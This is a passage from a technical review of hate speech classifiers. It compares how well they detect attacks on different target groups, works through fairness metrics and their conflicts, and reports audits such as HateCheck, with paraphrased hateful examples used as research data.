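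Disputed labels best explain why class is detected less well, since it has the lowest alpha. If annotators can't agree on whether a reply attacks people for being poor, a model can't reliably predict the label either. The one-vote rule makes this worse because some labels reflect only one annotator's judgment. If 30 of 100 class labels each came from a single annotator whose choice nobody could have predicted from the text, even an excellent model would find only about 70 of the 100.

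Annotators also disagreed a lot about politics, yet F1 is 20 points higher for politics than for women, where agreement (alpha) was slightly better. Political attacks probably benefit from distinctive vocabulary. When Pérez and colleagues continued the model's general training on unlabelled replies, its F1 for politics without context rose by 5.6 points, the largest gain for any characteristic. The model may have learned the names and nicknames of Argentine politicians from the extra text.

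Across all eight characteristics, F1 has about the same rank correlation with the number of hateful replies (0.76) as with alpha (0.71). Eight characteristics are too few to separate the two, especially since the more common ones also tend to have better agreement.

### Attacks that need context

The outlet's tweet raised F1 by 17 points for criminals, 12 for LGBTI people, 8 for class and 7 for racism. The other four characteristics gained about three points or less.

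Replies that attack criminals often don't say what their targets have done. For example, the researchers list under criminals a reply that compared some people to apes and called for their extermination. The reader was responding to a headline about a man who had taken a robber's gun and shot him dead. Without the headline, the reply looks like racism.

When the models weren't given the headline, they also flagged some harmless jokes. One reader, replying to news that 70% of Argentina's coronavirus cases were men, wrote that the virus was female. The models classified this as an attack on LGBTI people, presumably because remarks about who is or isn't a woman are typical of attacks on trans people.

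Misgendering, or referring to a trans person as the wrong gender, is hard to detect because it need not contain an offensive word. For example, one reader told a footballer to go and break some legs and called her "boy". This would seem like ordinary football banter without the headline, which said that she was about to become the first trans player in Argentina's professional tournament. The models flagged this reply when given the headline, but Pérez and colleagues report that the models usually miss misgendering and insults about trans people's genitals.

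A model can identify the topic from the word "transgender" in a headline, but to detect misgendering it must also link a noun or pronoun in the reply to the right person in the headline. Some of the 12-point gain may come only from the model learning that replies to such headlines are often hateful, which doesn't help it separate hateful replies from friendly ones.

Attacks based on stereotypes are hard to detect for a similar reason. One reader, commenting on government spending on slums, predicted that the people there would be the same misfits, but with Netflix. Another, replying to a headline that asked why there are no visible trans doctors, wrote that sick people can't heal sick people. Neither comment contains a slur or names the group it attacks, so detecting the insult requires knowledge of the stereotype. None of the classifiers detected either comment, whether or not they were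 given the headline.

Many attacks on women in the researchers' examples are also implicit, such as sexual jokes without a slur. This probably explains why women have the lowest F1, although they are neither the rarest nor the most disputed target, and why the tweet helps so little. Insults about a woman's weight add to the difficulty, and annotators also find them hard to classify.

### Frequency and its exceptions

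In Measuring Hate Speech, more common characteristics generally get higher scores. The characteristics, from most to least common, are gender, race, sexual orientation, religion, national origin, politics, disability and age. F1 is highest for the first four. Sachdeva and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds and so doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold. It is above 0.80 for the four most common characteristics, above 0.60 for politics and disability, and below 0.30 for age.

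Disability and age are the two rarest characteristics, but age is detected much less well, probably because annotators disagreed more about it. The paper's main text gives alphas of 0.60 to 0.75, but the appendix shows a wider range, from 0.341 for age to 0.797 for religion. Disability has an alpha of 0.744, so its labels are good and its main problem is probably rarity. Age is both rare and inconsistently labelled. Its sub-groups also range from children to pensioners, so it is hard to tell when a comment is about someone's age at all.

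The sub-group scores include clearer exceptions. The model was substantially better at identifying comments about transgender people than comments about men, although the two are about equally common. It also had a higher area under the precision-recall curve for comments about Asian people than for comments about Latinos, although comments about Asian people are rarer. Vocabulary may explain the first exception. Comments that contain "trans" are usually about trans people, while words such as "guy" and "he" appear in many comments that aren't about men as a group.

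Gupta and colleagues found a similar exception for race in the same corpus. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of posts about a group that the model finds and the share of other posts that it correctly leaves unlabelled. Unlike F1, balanced accuracy doesn't automatically fall when a label is rare. The figures below are for a model trained without any fairness adjustment.

| Racial group | Balanced accuracy |
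|---|---|
| Black | 86.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 |
| Latino | 81.1 |
| Asian | 80.3 |
| White | 75.0 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 |
| Native American | 65.0 |

The extremes in Gupta and colleagues' data fit the frequency explanation. About 22,000 posts target Black people and about 2,000 target Native Americans, and the scores for the two groups differ by 21.9 points. But Middle Eastern and white people are targeted about equally often, and their scores still differ by 9.9 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some groups may be easier to identify. In HateXplain, posts about Africans are the most common, but the model scored 76.8 for them and 81.8 for Asians.

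In *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared how rarity and language affect detection. They trained a BERT model on a dataset whose annotators had written posts to fool earlier classifiers, then measured its accuracy for 15 target groups. They also measured word overlap, the share of a group's most frequent words that are also among the most frequent in the rest of the data. The table shows nine of the groups.

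| Target group | Training posts | Word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Black people | 1,580 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gay people | 580 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Immigrants | 545 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| South Asians | 274 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Gay men | 217 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| East Asians | 144 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Black women | 144 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

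The model got better at judging posts about Black people as the researchers added training posts about them in stages. Across the 15 groups, however, accuracy is only weakly related to the number of training posts (a rank correlation of 0.36) and to word overlap (0.41). For example, the model is much more accurate on posts about South Asians than on posts about women, although it had only a sixth as many training posts about South Asians.

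The model is right about 74% of posts for East Asians but only 41% for Black women. The two groups have the same number of training posts and almost the same overlap, so neither rarity nor unusual vocabulary can explain the difference. The model also does far worse on Black women and gay men, who are both intersectional targets, than on Black people or gay people in general. It may have failed to learn the stereotypes that apply only to the combination. These figures are rough, though, since a group needed only 25 test posts to be included, and accuracy also depends on how many of a group's posts are hateful.

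### Training on one target and testing on another

Targets that are rare in the training data would be much less of a problem if a classifier trained on attacks against one group, such as Jews, could also recognise attacks on another, such as women. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested this for ten target groups.

The posts came from four English datasets, including Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain, that let annotators name any target group. One researcher sorted the names into broader groups, so that "trans men" became part of "LGBTQ+ people". Posts about an intersectional target, such as Chinese women, went into both the Asian people and women groups. A group needed at least 900 hateful posts to qualify.

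The researchers took equal numbers of each group's hateful posts from the four datasets, so that a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising one dataset's style. If a dataset had too few, they repeated its posts up to twice. They then set the share of hateful posts at 30%. They did not equalise the size of the groups, so the training set for women had 27,960 posts and the one for Christians had 1,816.

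The researchers trained a small version of BERT on each group five times and averaged the results. The classifiers had a mean F1 of 69 on the group they were trained on and 32 on the other nine. A program that flagged every post would have scored 46, because 30% of the posts were hateful. The classifier trained on attacks against Jews scored highest of all on its own target, at 79.9, and lowest of all on women, at 14.3.

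The losses were smaller between similar targets. A classifier trained on attacks against women scored 57.3 on attacks against LGBTQ+ people and 35.2 on attacks against Asians. To check this pattern, Yoder and colleagues combined the groups into three categories.

| Training posts | F1 on gender or sexuality | F1 on race or ethnicity | F1 on religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender or sexuality | 70.9 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
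| Race or ethnicity | 41.8 | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| Religion | 30.2 | 56.3 | 78.5 |

A classifier trained to detect racism seems to detect religious hatred almost as well, but not sexism or homophobia. Racial and religious hatred are hard to separate, since people often treat Muslims and Arabs as the same group, and attack Jews both as a religion and as a race. The 73.7 may also be a little too high, because posts about targets that fit two categories went into both.

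The researchers then regrouped the targets by social power. A classifier trained on attacks against marginalised groups scored 72.8 on such attacks and 61.3 on attacks against dominant groups, such as men, white people and Christians. A classifier trained on attacks against dominant groups scored 57.9 on those groups and 42.1 on marginalised ones. The researchers concluded that the type of identity affects the language of hate speech more than its social power does.

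This comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because each side of the division by power includes targets from all three categories. The training data for marginalised groups therefore already contains racism, religious hatred and sexism. But the results for single groups support the same conclusion. The classifier trained on attacks against women scored 58.6 on attacks against men, higher than the 47.2 scored by the classifier trained on those attacks.

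To test whether attacks on dominant groups confuse classifiers, Yoder and colleagues also removed these attacks from seven datasets. Performance improved significantly on two. Removing attacks on other, equally common targets also improved performance on two datasets and reduced it on a third, so attacks on dominant groups don't seem to be especially confusing.

The amount of training data probably affects transfer somewhat, since the classifier for women had the most data and did best on other groups. Yoder and colleagues doubt that it matters much, because classifiers with little data still did well on similar targets. Another result supports their view. The classifier for LGBTQ+ people had almost six times as much training data as the one for men, but it averaged only 21 on other groups, while the classifier for men averaged 33.

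The words most typical of each group help explain the results. Antisemitic posts refer to gas and ovens, attacks on Muslims and Arabs to bombs and terrorists, and attacks on LGBTQ+ people to bathrooms. These words come from a particular history, stereotype or political dispute, so they do little to help detect attacks on other groups. All four datasets are in English and mostly reflect Europe and North America, and the groupings may differ elsewhere.

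### Transfer in newer models

Larger models have the same weakness. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, to mark threats in posts. It scored 73.8 on new posts from the same dataset, but only 56.6 on synthetic posts that paired the same kinds of threats with all targets equally often. Most of its errors were missed threats. For example, it marked "should be shot" as a threat in a post about lesbians but not in one about Indigenous Australians.

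The model had seen these expressions before, so it had apparently learned to connect threats with particular targets. When the researchers trained it on the balanced synthetic posts instead, it scored 76.1 on similar posts and 73.0 on the original dataset. Part of the problem therefore comes from the training data, where each group mostly appears with the stereotypes people usually apply to it.

Calabrese and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 8,000 synthetic posts for testing full hate speech detection. Some posts have targets that were absent from training, such as pregnant women, veterans and Nepalese people, while others have unfamiliar insults or expressions of disagreement. Gemma and a similar model, LLaMA, had a micro F1 above 75 on the original dataset but only 46 to 47 on the benchmark. The drop can't all be due to new targets, since the benchmark also tests these other difficulties.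 Some of the benchmark's labels are also wrong, as an expert who checked 800 posts found the right label on about 76%.

The difficulty of an unseen target also depends on which targets remain in the training data. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) describes two tests on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. One excludes all posts about religion and sexual orientation from training, and the other excludes those about age and disability. The results of Yoder and colleagues suggest that religion should be easier to recognise than age or disability, because the training data still includes posts about the closely related targets of race and national origin, but nothing as close to age or disability. A good average across unseen targets can therefore hide a failure on those least like the targets in training.

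### What a missing label does

A classifier can learn to miss attacks on a group if its training data contains them but the labeling scheme has no category for them. If annotators can only choose between racism, sexism and "not hateful", they have to label a post that mocks poor people as not hateful. The classifier then learns to label similar posts the same way, which is worse than having no such posts in the training data.

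This can also harm groups that do have a label. Suppose 100 training posts complain that certain people don't want to work. Of these, 80 attack poor people, who have no label, and 20 attack an ethnic group. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, its loss is lowest when it gives every post a 20% probability of being hateful. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses all 100, including the 20 that annotators labelled correctly. Without the other 80 posts, it would have learned to flag the complaint.

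Designers sometimes leave a group out of a hate speech policy on purpose. Under the policy that Calabrese and colleagues use, calling artists parasites does not count as hateful because being an artist isn't a protected characteristic. A model trained on such data has to learn which groups the policy covers as well as which words are degrading. If the policy later adds a group, a model trained on the old examples will still learn that attacks on that group are acceptable.

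The catch-all label "other" at least records that a post is hateful, but it combines targets that may have nothing in common. Experiments by Yoder and colleagues suggest that a model will have difficulty learning a pattern from such a mix. Every model tested on *AraTar* had this difficulty with the dataset's catch-all category for gender hatred.

Missing labels also distort test scores. In the dataset that Calabrese and colleagues started from, annotators had marked only one harmful element per post, even if the post contained both a threat and a dehumanising comparison. The model trained on balanced posts found many of the unmarked threats, which were scored as false alarms. A classifier can lose points in the same way for recognising attacks on a neglected group.

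*HateDay* compared the targets that academic datasets cover in each language or country with the targets of hateful tweets in a random sample from a single day. Political hatred in particular was more common on Twitter than in academic work. Detectors did better where the two sets of targets matched more closely, while the amount of detection resources made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that labelling a few thousand attacks on a neglected target would help more than adding the same number for a target that datasets already cover well.

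## Measures of fairness across target groups, and when they conflict

Researchers have proposed many measures of whether a detector treats groups equally. A detector can pass one and fail another, because each measure tracks a different kind of harm.

### What unequal errors do

Missed attacks leave a group less protected, and false alarms suppress harmless talk about it. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 595 test posts about gay people as hateful, but 508 of them were harmless. In one typical false alarm, the writer said they were glad to be gay.

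Uneven errors also distort estimates of how much abuse each group receives. Suppose people post 1,000 attacks on each of two groups, and a detector finds 85% of the attacks on the first and 65% of those on the second. The counts are then 850 and 650, so the first group seems to receive 31% more abuse than the second. If false alarms are rare, a researcher who knows the detector's recall for each group can correct the counts by dividing each by that group's recall (650/0.65 = 1,000). But measuring recall requires a labelled sample for every group, and rarely attacked groups have the fewest labelled posts.

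False positives can also mislead researchers. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that a toxicity classifier was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was only 0.12, but a study relying on the classifier would overstate how toxic these comments are.

If a post attacks both groups, a moderator may need only one of the two labels to remove it. With the same recall as before, and assuming the detector finds each target independently, it finds at least one target in 95% of such posts (1 − 0.15 × 0.35) and both in only 55% (0.85 × 0.65). Moderators would then remove nearly all of these posts, but a count of attacks on both groups would miss almost half of them, and the second group's count would still be 35% too low. A missed label can also affect removal if the rule depends on the target,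 as with Meta's weaker protection for migrants.

Gaps between groups can also grow when one classifier feeds another. In *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) warn of this for software that first selects claims worth checking and then judges them. If a hate speech pipeline has two steps, each with recall of 0.85 for one group and 0.65 for the other, it finds 72% of the attacks on the first group and 42% of those on the second, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

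### Comparing error rates

The meaning of "a group's posts" depends on the task. In hate speech detection, they are the posts about the group, and the base rate is the share of them that is hateful. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) collected online comments labeled for toxicity rather than hate. Of the comments about gay and lesbian people, 28% were toxic, compared with 14% of those about women. In target detection, any post can get the group's label, so the base rate is the share of all posts that target the group.

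*Equal opportunity* requires the same recall for every group. In the loan example from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. A hate speech detector meets this requirement if it finds the same share of the attacks on each group.

*Equalized odds* requires equal false-positive rates as well. If Y is the correct answer (1 or 0), Ŷ the prediction and A the group, then

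Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y)

must be the same for every group a, both when y = 1 and when y = 0. A perfect detector satisfies this, but so does one that never flags anything.

*Accuracy parity* requires the same share of correct decisions for every group. It doesn't distinguish between misses and false alarms, so it can hold even when one group has more misses and another has more false alarms.

Researchers also need to measure how far a detector is from equality. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists the *false-positive equality difference* and the *false-negative equality difference*, which add up each group's distance from the overall rate:

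FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_g|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR_g|

In the example with 1,000 attacks on each group, the false-negative rates are 0.15 and 0.35 and the overall rate is 0.25, so FNED is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Because these measures are sums, they tend to rise with the number of groups. Ten groups that are each 0.05 from the overall rate give a total of 0.50, although the classifier does not do badly on any of them.

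All these measures can improve when a detector gets worse. If recall fell to 0.60 for both groups, the detector would satisfy equal opportunity and FNED would be zero, but both groups would have less protection. The *worst-group criterion*, also called min-max, avoids this by judging a detector only by its result for the group it serves worst. The original detector is better by this criterion because its lowest recall is 0.65. However, the criterion doesn't measure how much better the detector does for other groups, and its result can depend on a handful of test posts if the worst-served group is small.

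| Criterion | What it compares | Harm it tracks | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, FNED | Missed attacks | Unequal protection, undercounting | False alarms |
| FPED | False alarms | Suppressed talk about a group | Missed attacks |
| Equalized odds | Both rates separately | All of the above | Poor results for everyone |
| Accuracy parity | All errors together | Unequal reliability overall | Which kind of error a group suffers |
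| Worst group | The lowest score | Neglect of one group | Gaps among the other groups |

Reporting the rates separately is safer than combining them. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports separate gaps between groups in accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate for hate speech detection, measured on equal numbers of examples per group.

The test posts must also be comparable across groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) swapped the group named in otherwise identical sentences and found that the gaps between groups in missed hate speech remained, while the gaps in false alarms mostly shrank. One model had wrongly flagged 13 statements about Black people, but eight contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups.

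### Measures without a threshold

Error rates depend on the threshold. Two groups can have equal recall at a threshold of 0.5 and unequal recall at 0.7, and platforms may apply different thresholds to the same scores. Borkan and colleagues therefore based their measures on ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one. They calculate it three times for each group, each time on a different set of posts.

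| Measure | Toxic posts | Harmless posts | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | Confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Not about the group | About the group | False alarms |
| BNSP AUC | About the group | Not about the group | Missed attacks |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for the reverse, where the background is all posts not about the group. For template sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It could tell toxic sentences with the word from harmless ones, but more often than not it scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences without the word. No single threshold could work well for both sets of sentences, although a separate threshold for those with the word would have worked well.

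Smaller shifts in scores may not affect the three AUCs. To detect them, Borkan and colleagues added the *average equality gap*, which for toxic posts is

1/2 − Pr(a toxic background post scores higher than a toxic post about the group)

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero is best. A negative value means that attacks on the group tend to get lower scores than other attacks. In a simulation where one group's scores were slightly too high, the gap was 0.42, even though every AUC was at least 0.99. Borkan and colleagues don't consider every such shift harmful, since one threshold could still separate toxic from harmless posts in both groups.

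*HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the dataset of that name, combines the AUCs of ten groups into one number with a generalized mean:

M = ((1/N) × Σ m_g^p)^(1/p)

Here m_g is the AUC for one group and N is the number of groups. A negative p gives the lowest values more influence, so M falls between the average AUC and the lowest one. With p = −5, AUCs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 give M = 0.71, while their plain average is 0.80.

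These measures suit hate speech detection better than target detection. Subgroup and BPSN AUCs both need negative examples about the group, but under the broad meaning of "target", every post about a group should get that group's label, so no such examples exist. A platform also has to choose a threshold, and good AUCs don't guarantee equal error rates across groups at that threshold.

### Are misses and false alarms equally bad?

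Gupta and colleagues argue that target detection needs a different fairness criterion from most other decisions. Fairness research usually concerns goods and burdens, such as loans and bail, where one kind of error is worse than the other. In target detection, the labels are the groups themselves, and mistaking a post about Latinos for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider errors symmetric and prefer accuracy parity to equalized odds. They accept that missing toxic posts more often for some groups can be unjust in toxicity detection, but they treat finding the target as a separate, earlier task.

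However, their example doesn't show that misses and false alarms are equally bad. Mistaking a post about Latinos for one about Black people is a miss for Latinos and a false alarm for Black people, and the opposite mistake also consists of one miss and one false alarm. The two mistakes are therefore equally bad whenever each kind of error does the same harm to both groups, even if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. This is a good reason to treat groups alike, but equalized odds does that too. Many errors in multi-label detection also don't swap one group for another, since a model can miss a post's only target without predicting a different one.

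Whether false alarms and misses are equally bad depends on how the classifier is used. Gupta and colleagues mention recommending films and music, where missing a relevant item and showing an irrelevant one may be about equally annoying. When a researcher counts the posts that target each group, a group's total is correct if it has as many false alarms as misses, but anyone who reads those posts will still find some that were wrongly included.

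In moderation, misses and false alarms probably do different amounts of harm. If a platform checks a post for hate against a group only when the target detector identifies that group as a target, a miss can mean the post is never checked for that hate, while a false alarm may only cause an unnecessary check. Neumann and colleagues similarly argue that selecting a claim for a misinformation check needn't harm anyone if the check is accurate. They add that no check is perfectly accurate, so false alarms at the first step also matter.

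Few studies have measured what people think of the two errors. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 160 social media users about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. Half the participants could use any number to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed, and the researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to 100.

| | Correct decision | Wrong decision | Difference |
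|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweet | 18.2 | −28.1 | 46.2 |
| Harmless tweet | 36.3 | −16.7 | 53.0 |

When participants rated wrong decisions, they disliked missed hate speech more than false alarms, yet Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished. Their conclusion has some support if we compare the ratings of correct and wrong decisions, because the difference is slightly larger for harmless tweets than for hateful ones. For the other participants, who used a fixed 100-point scale, the differences were almost equal, at 139 and 137.

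The choice between these two ways of counting affects the best threshold. If a detector's probabilities are accurate, it should flag a post when the probability of hate exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The ratings of wrong decisions alone give a threshold of 0.37, while the differences between ratings give 0.53, so the survey is only weak evidence against treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Its respondents were also general users rather than members of attacked groups, and it covered detecting hate speech, not identifying its targets.

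### Equalized odds and accuracy parity

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a classifier generally can't satisfy both criteria. Their first theorem allows just two exceptions, when the groups have equal base rates or when the classifier predicts at random, but only the first is correct.

Let π be a group's base rate, TPR the true-positive rate (recall) and TNR the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate). Then

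accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR = TNR + π × (TPR − TNR)

Under equalized odds, TPR and TNR are the same for groups A and B, so subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves

accuracy gap = (π_A − π_B) × (TPR − TNR)

The gap is zero if the base rates are equal or if TPR = TNR. The second condition means that the share of true cases the classifier misses equals the share of other cases it wrongly flags. It is equivalent to TPR + FPR = 1, which Gupta and colleagues derive in their proof but mistakenly describe as random prediction. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) makes the same mistake.

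*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can flag the same share of every group's posts only if base rates are equal or its true positive rate (TPR) equals its false positive rate (FPR). A classifier that predicts at random has TPR = FPR because it flags true cases and other posts equally often. The condition TPR + FPR = 1 belongs to a different conflict, and both conditions hold only when each rate is 0.5, as with a fair coin. A classifier can meet the condition TPR + FPR = 1 without guessing, as a perfect classifier does with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

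Zhao, Coston and colleagues had already derived the correct result in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). They give the same formula, with the gap equal to the difference in base rates times |FPR − FNR|, and conclude that a classifier can satisfy both criteria. Gupta and colleagues cite this paper for their definition of accuracy parity.

The paper's worked example also shows that the criteria are compatible. It has 200 posts, of which 100 target group A and 20 target group B. The first two cases in the table come from the paper, and the third is a counterexample to the theorem.

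| Case | Group | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for equalized odds | A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| | B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Optimised for accuracy parity | A | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | B | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Counterexample | A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

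In the first case, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.10) × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.04, the gap between 0.75 and 0.71. The counterexample has the same unequal base rates but no gap.

The second case almost satisfies equalized odds as well. A classifier with a TPR of exactly 0.77 would find 15.4 of the 20 posts that target group B. Gupta and colleagues use whole posts, so theirs finds 15, and the TPR for that group falls to 0.75. Apart from rounding, both of their cases satisfy equalized odds, and the second also satisfies accuracy parity because its TPR and TNR are equal. The second classifier is also more accurate overall, with 92 errors compared with 108 for the first.

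Their second theorem states that a classifier can have zero FPED and FNED and also satisfy accuracy parity only if base rates are equal. But FPED and FNED are both zero exactly when equalized odds holds, so the counterexample refutes this theorem too. The last equation in the printed proof omits the error rates, so both sides multiply out to the same product for any base rates.

If base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds will be more accurate for some groups than for others, unless its TPR equals its TNR. The gap is often tiny. In the Argentine corpus, about 2.3% of all replies attack women and 1.4% attack people for their class, so under equalized odds the two accuracies would differ by less than one percentage point. In Gupta and colleagues' data from Measuring Hate Speech, roughly half of the posts target Black people and 4% target Native Americans.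 With a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9, the gap would be about 4.5 points.

Developers could remove the gap by choosing a threshold at which TPR equals TNR, but this is rarely sensible when few posts carry the label. If 1% of posts carry it and both rates are 0.9, the classifier finds 9 of the 10 true cases in 1,000 posts and wrongly labels 99 others, so only about 8% of the labels it applies are correct.

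### The measure that Gupta and colleagues report

Judged by plain accuracy, a model that never named Native Americans might seem to serve them better than Black people, whom it would have to identify in half of the posts from Measuring Hate Speech. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by training their model on a weighted loss that corresponds to balanced accuracy, which they also report in their results:

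balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Equalized odds requires groups to have the same TPR and TNR. The base rate doesn't appear in this formula, so equalized odds also guarantees equal balanced accuracy, and the conflict described in the theorems can't arise for the measure the paper uses.

Balanced accuracy also weights individual errors unequally. About 2,000 posts in the data target Native Americans and about 43,000 don't, so missing one post that targets them lowers the score as much as about 21 false alarms. For Black people, a miss and a false alarm count almost equally. Giving more weight to misses for rare groups is reasonable, but it differs from the equal weighting argued for in the paper.

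Equal balanced accuracy is also a weaker requirement than equalized odds. A group with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6 has the same balanced accuracy, 0.75, as one with a TPR of 0.6 and a TNR of 0.9, but the classifier misses 10% of the posts targeting the first group and 40% of those targeting the second. Anyone using balanced accuracy to compare protection or counts should therefore also report recall (TPR).

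### The conflict with precision

Gupta and colleagues object to equalized odds for a practical reason that doesn't depend on the theorems. In the first case of their example, the classifier labels 70 posts as targeting group B, but only 16 of them do. If developers used these labels to train a toxicity detector for each group, the detector for group B would learn mostly from posts that don't target that group. The labels would also make group B seem to be targeted 3.5 times as often as it is.

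Accuracy parity hardly improves precision, which is the problem here. In the second case, 15 of 56 labels for group B are correct, so the group's precision rises only from 23% to 27%, compared with 77% for group A.

*Predictive parity* addresses the objection by requiring equal precision for every group. But it conflicts with equalized odds, because precision is lower for a rarer label when the error rates are the same. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains that an imperfect classifier can't satisfy both criteria if base rates differ.

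A classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity, but only if its false-positive rates differ between the groups. To keep a recall of 0.80 for group B and match group A's precision of 73%, it could wrongly label only 6 of the 180 posts that don't target group B as targeting it. That is a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 30% for group A.

The conflict matters less if small differences are acceptable. Bell and Bynum (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models come close to equal false-negative rates, false-positive rates and precision at the same time when base rates differ moderately. Lower false-positive rates also reduce the conflict. If the classifier in the example kept its recall of 0.80 but wrongly labelled only 1% of other posts for each group, its precision would be 99% for group A and 90% for group B.

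## How hate speech detectors err by target group

Auditors disagree about which groups hate speech detectors serve worst. Some audits found that detectors perform worst on attacks on women, while another found that they perform best on these attacks. The audits used different detectors, test posts and ways of counting errors.

### HateCheck

In 2021, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English test sentences. Ordinary test data shows how often a detector is wrong but seldom why, so HateCheck divides its sentences into 29 tests, each of a single ability. One test covers slurs with altered spelling, and another covers sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it.

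Most HateCheck sentences come from templates such as "I feel nothing but contempt for [group]" (an invented example). Each template is filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. If a detector flags the sentence for six groups but not for the seventh, the change of group must have caused the different result.

According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, fine-tuned versions of BERT made about twice as many errors on abusive sentences about women as on those about other groups, and GPT-3.5 later had the same weakness. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, did better. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) summarises its HateCheck results as showing no systematic bias against any group, although the classifier struggled with negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

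### The same sentence about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* applied this test to four language models in September 2026. It focused on the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. Each model had to label every sentence "hateful" or "non-hateful" and give its confidence and a brief reason.

They measured each group's *excess error*, which is how much more often a model errs on that group than on the other six:

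Δ_g = (1/|T|) × Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) × Σ_(h≠g) e_th ]

T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise. The inner sum counts the errors on the same template for the other six groups. The result is an excess false-negative rate for hateful templates and an excess false-positive rate for harmless ones. A template that the model gets wrong for all seven groups cancels out.

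| Model | Balanced accuracy | Attacks on women missed, of 325 | Average missed per other group | Excess false-negative rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 30 | 3.0 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 16 | 1.7 | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 points |

The averages in the fourth column are calculated from the published excess rates. For Hy4, (30 − 3)/325 is 8.3%. Hy4 also missed 15 attacks on immigrants, an excess of 2.9 points, which leaves about three misses across the other five groups combined. MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy of the four models but almost no gap, so overall accuracy does not show whether a model misses more attacks on women than on other groups.

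The researchers then compared the reasons the models gave, using search patterns for phrases such as "personal dislike" and "protected group". Hy4 described the sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a group in 73% of the cases where it missed an attack on women, compared with 4% of the cases where it correctly flagged the same sentences about other groups. The figures were 56% and 7% for DeepSeek, and 67% and 6% for GLM. In 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, the model classed the sentence as personal when it was about women but as an attack on a protected group when it was about someone else. One template is a threat to murder "that" member of a group. GLM attributed the version about a woman to exaggerated frustration with an individual, but classified the version about a trans person as hate speech.

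Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. "Woman" is the everyday word for half of all adults, and people use it even when a person's sex has nothing to do with the quarrel, whereas few people write "that trans person" unless the trait matters to them. A model that treats the two threats differently might therefore be right more often than not on real posts. This can't explain every miss, because Hy4 also failed to flag a sentence calling women in general sickening. The models also usually flag personal abuse. All four wrongly flagged the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these contain abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, which HateCheck counts as non-hateful.

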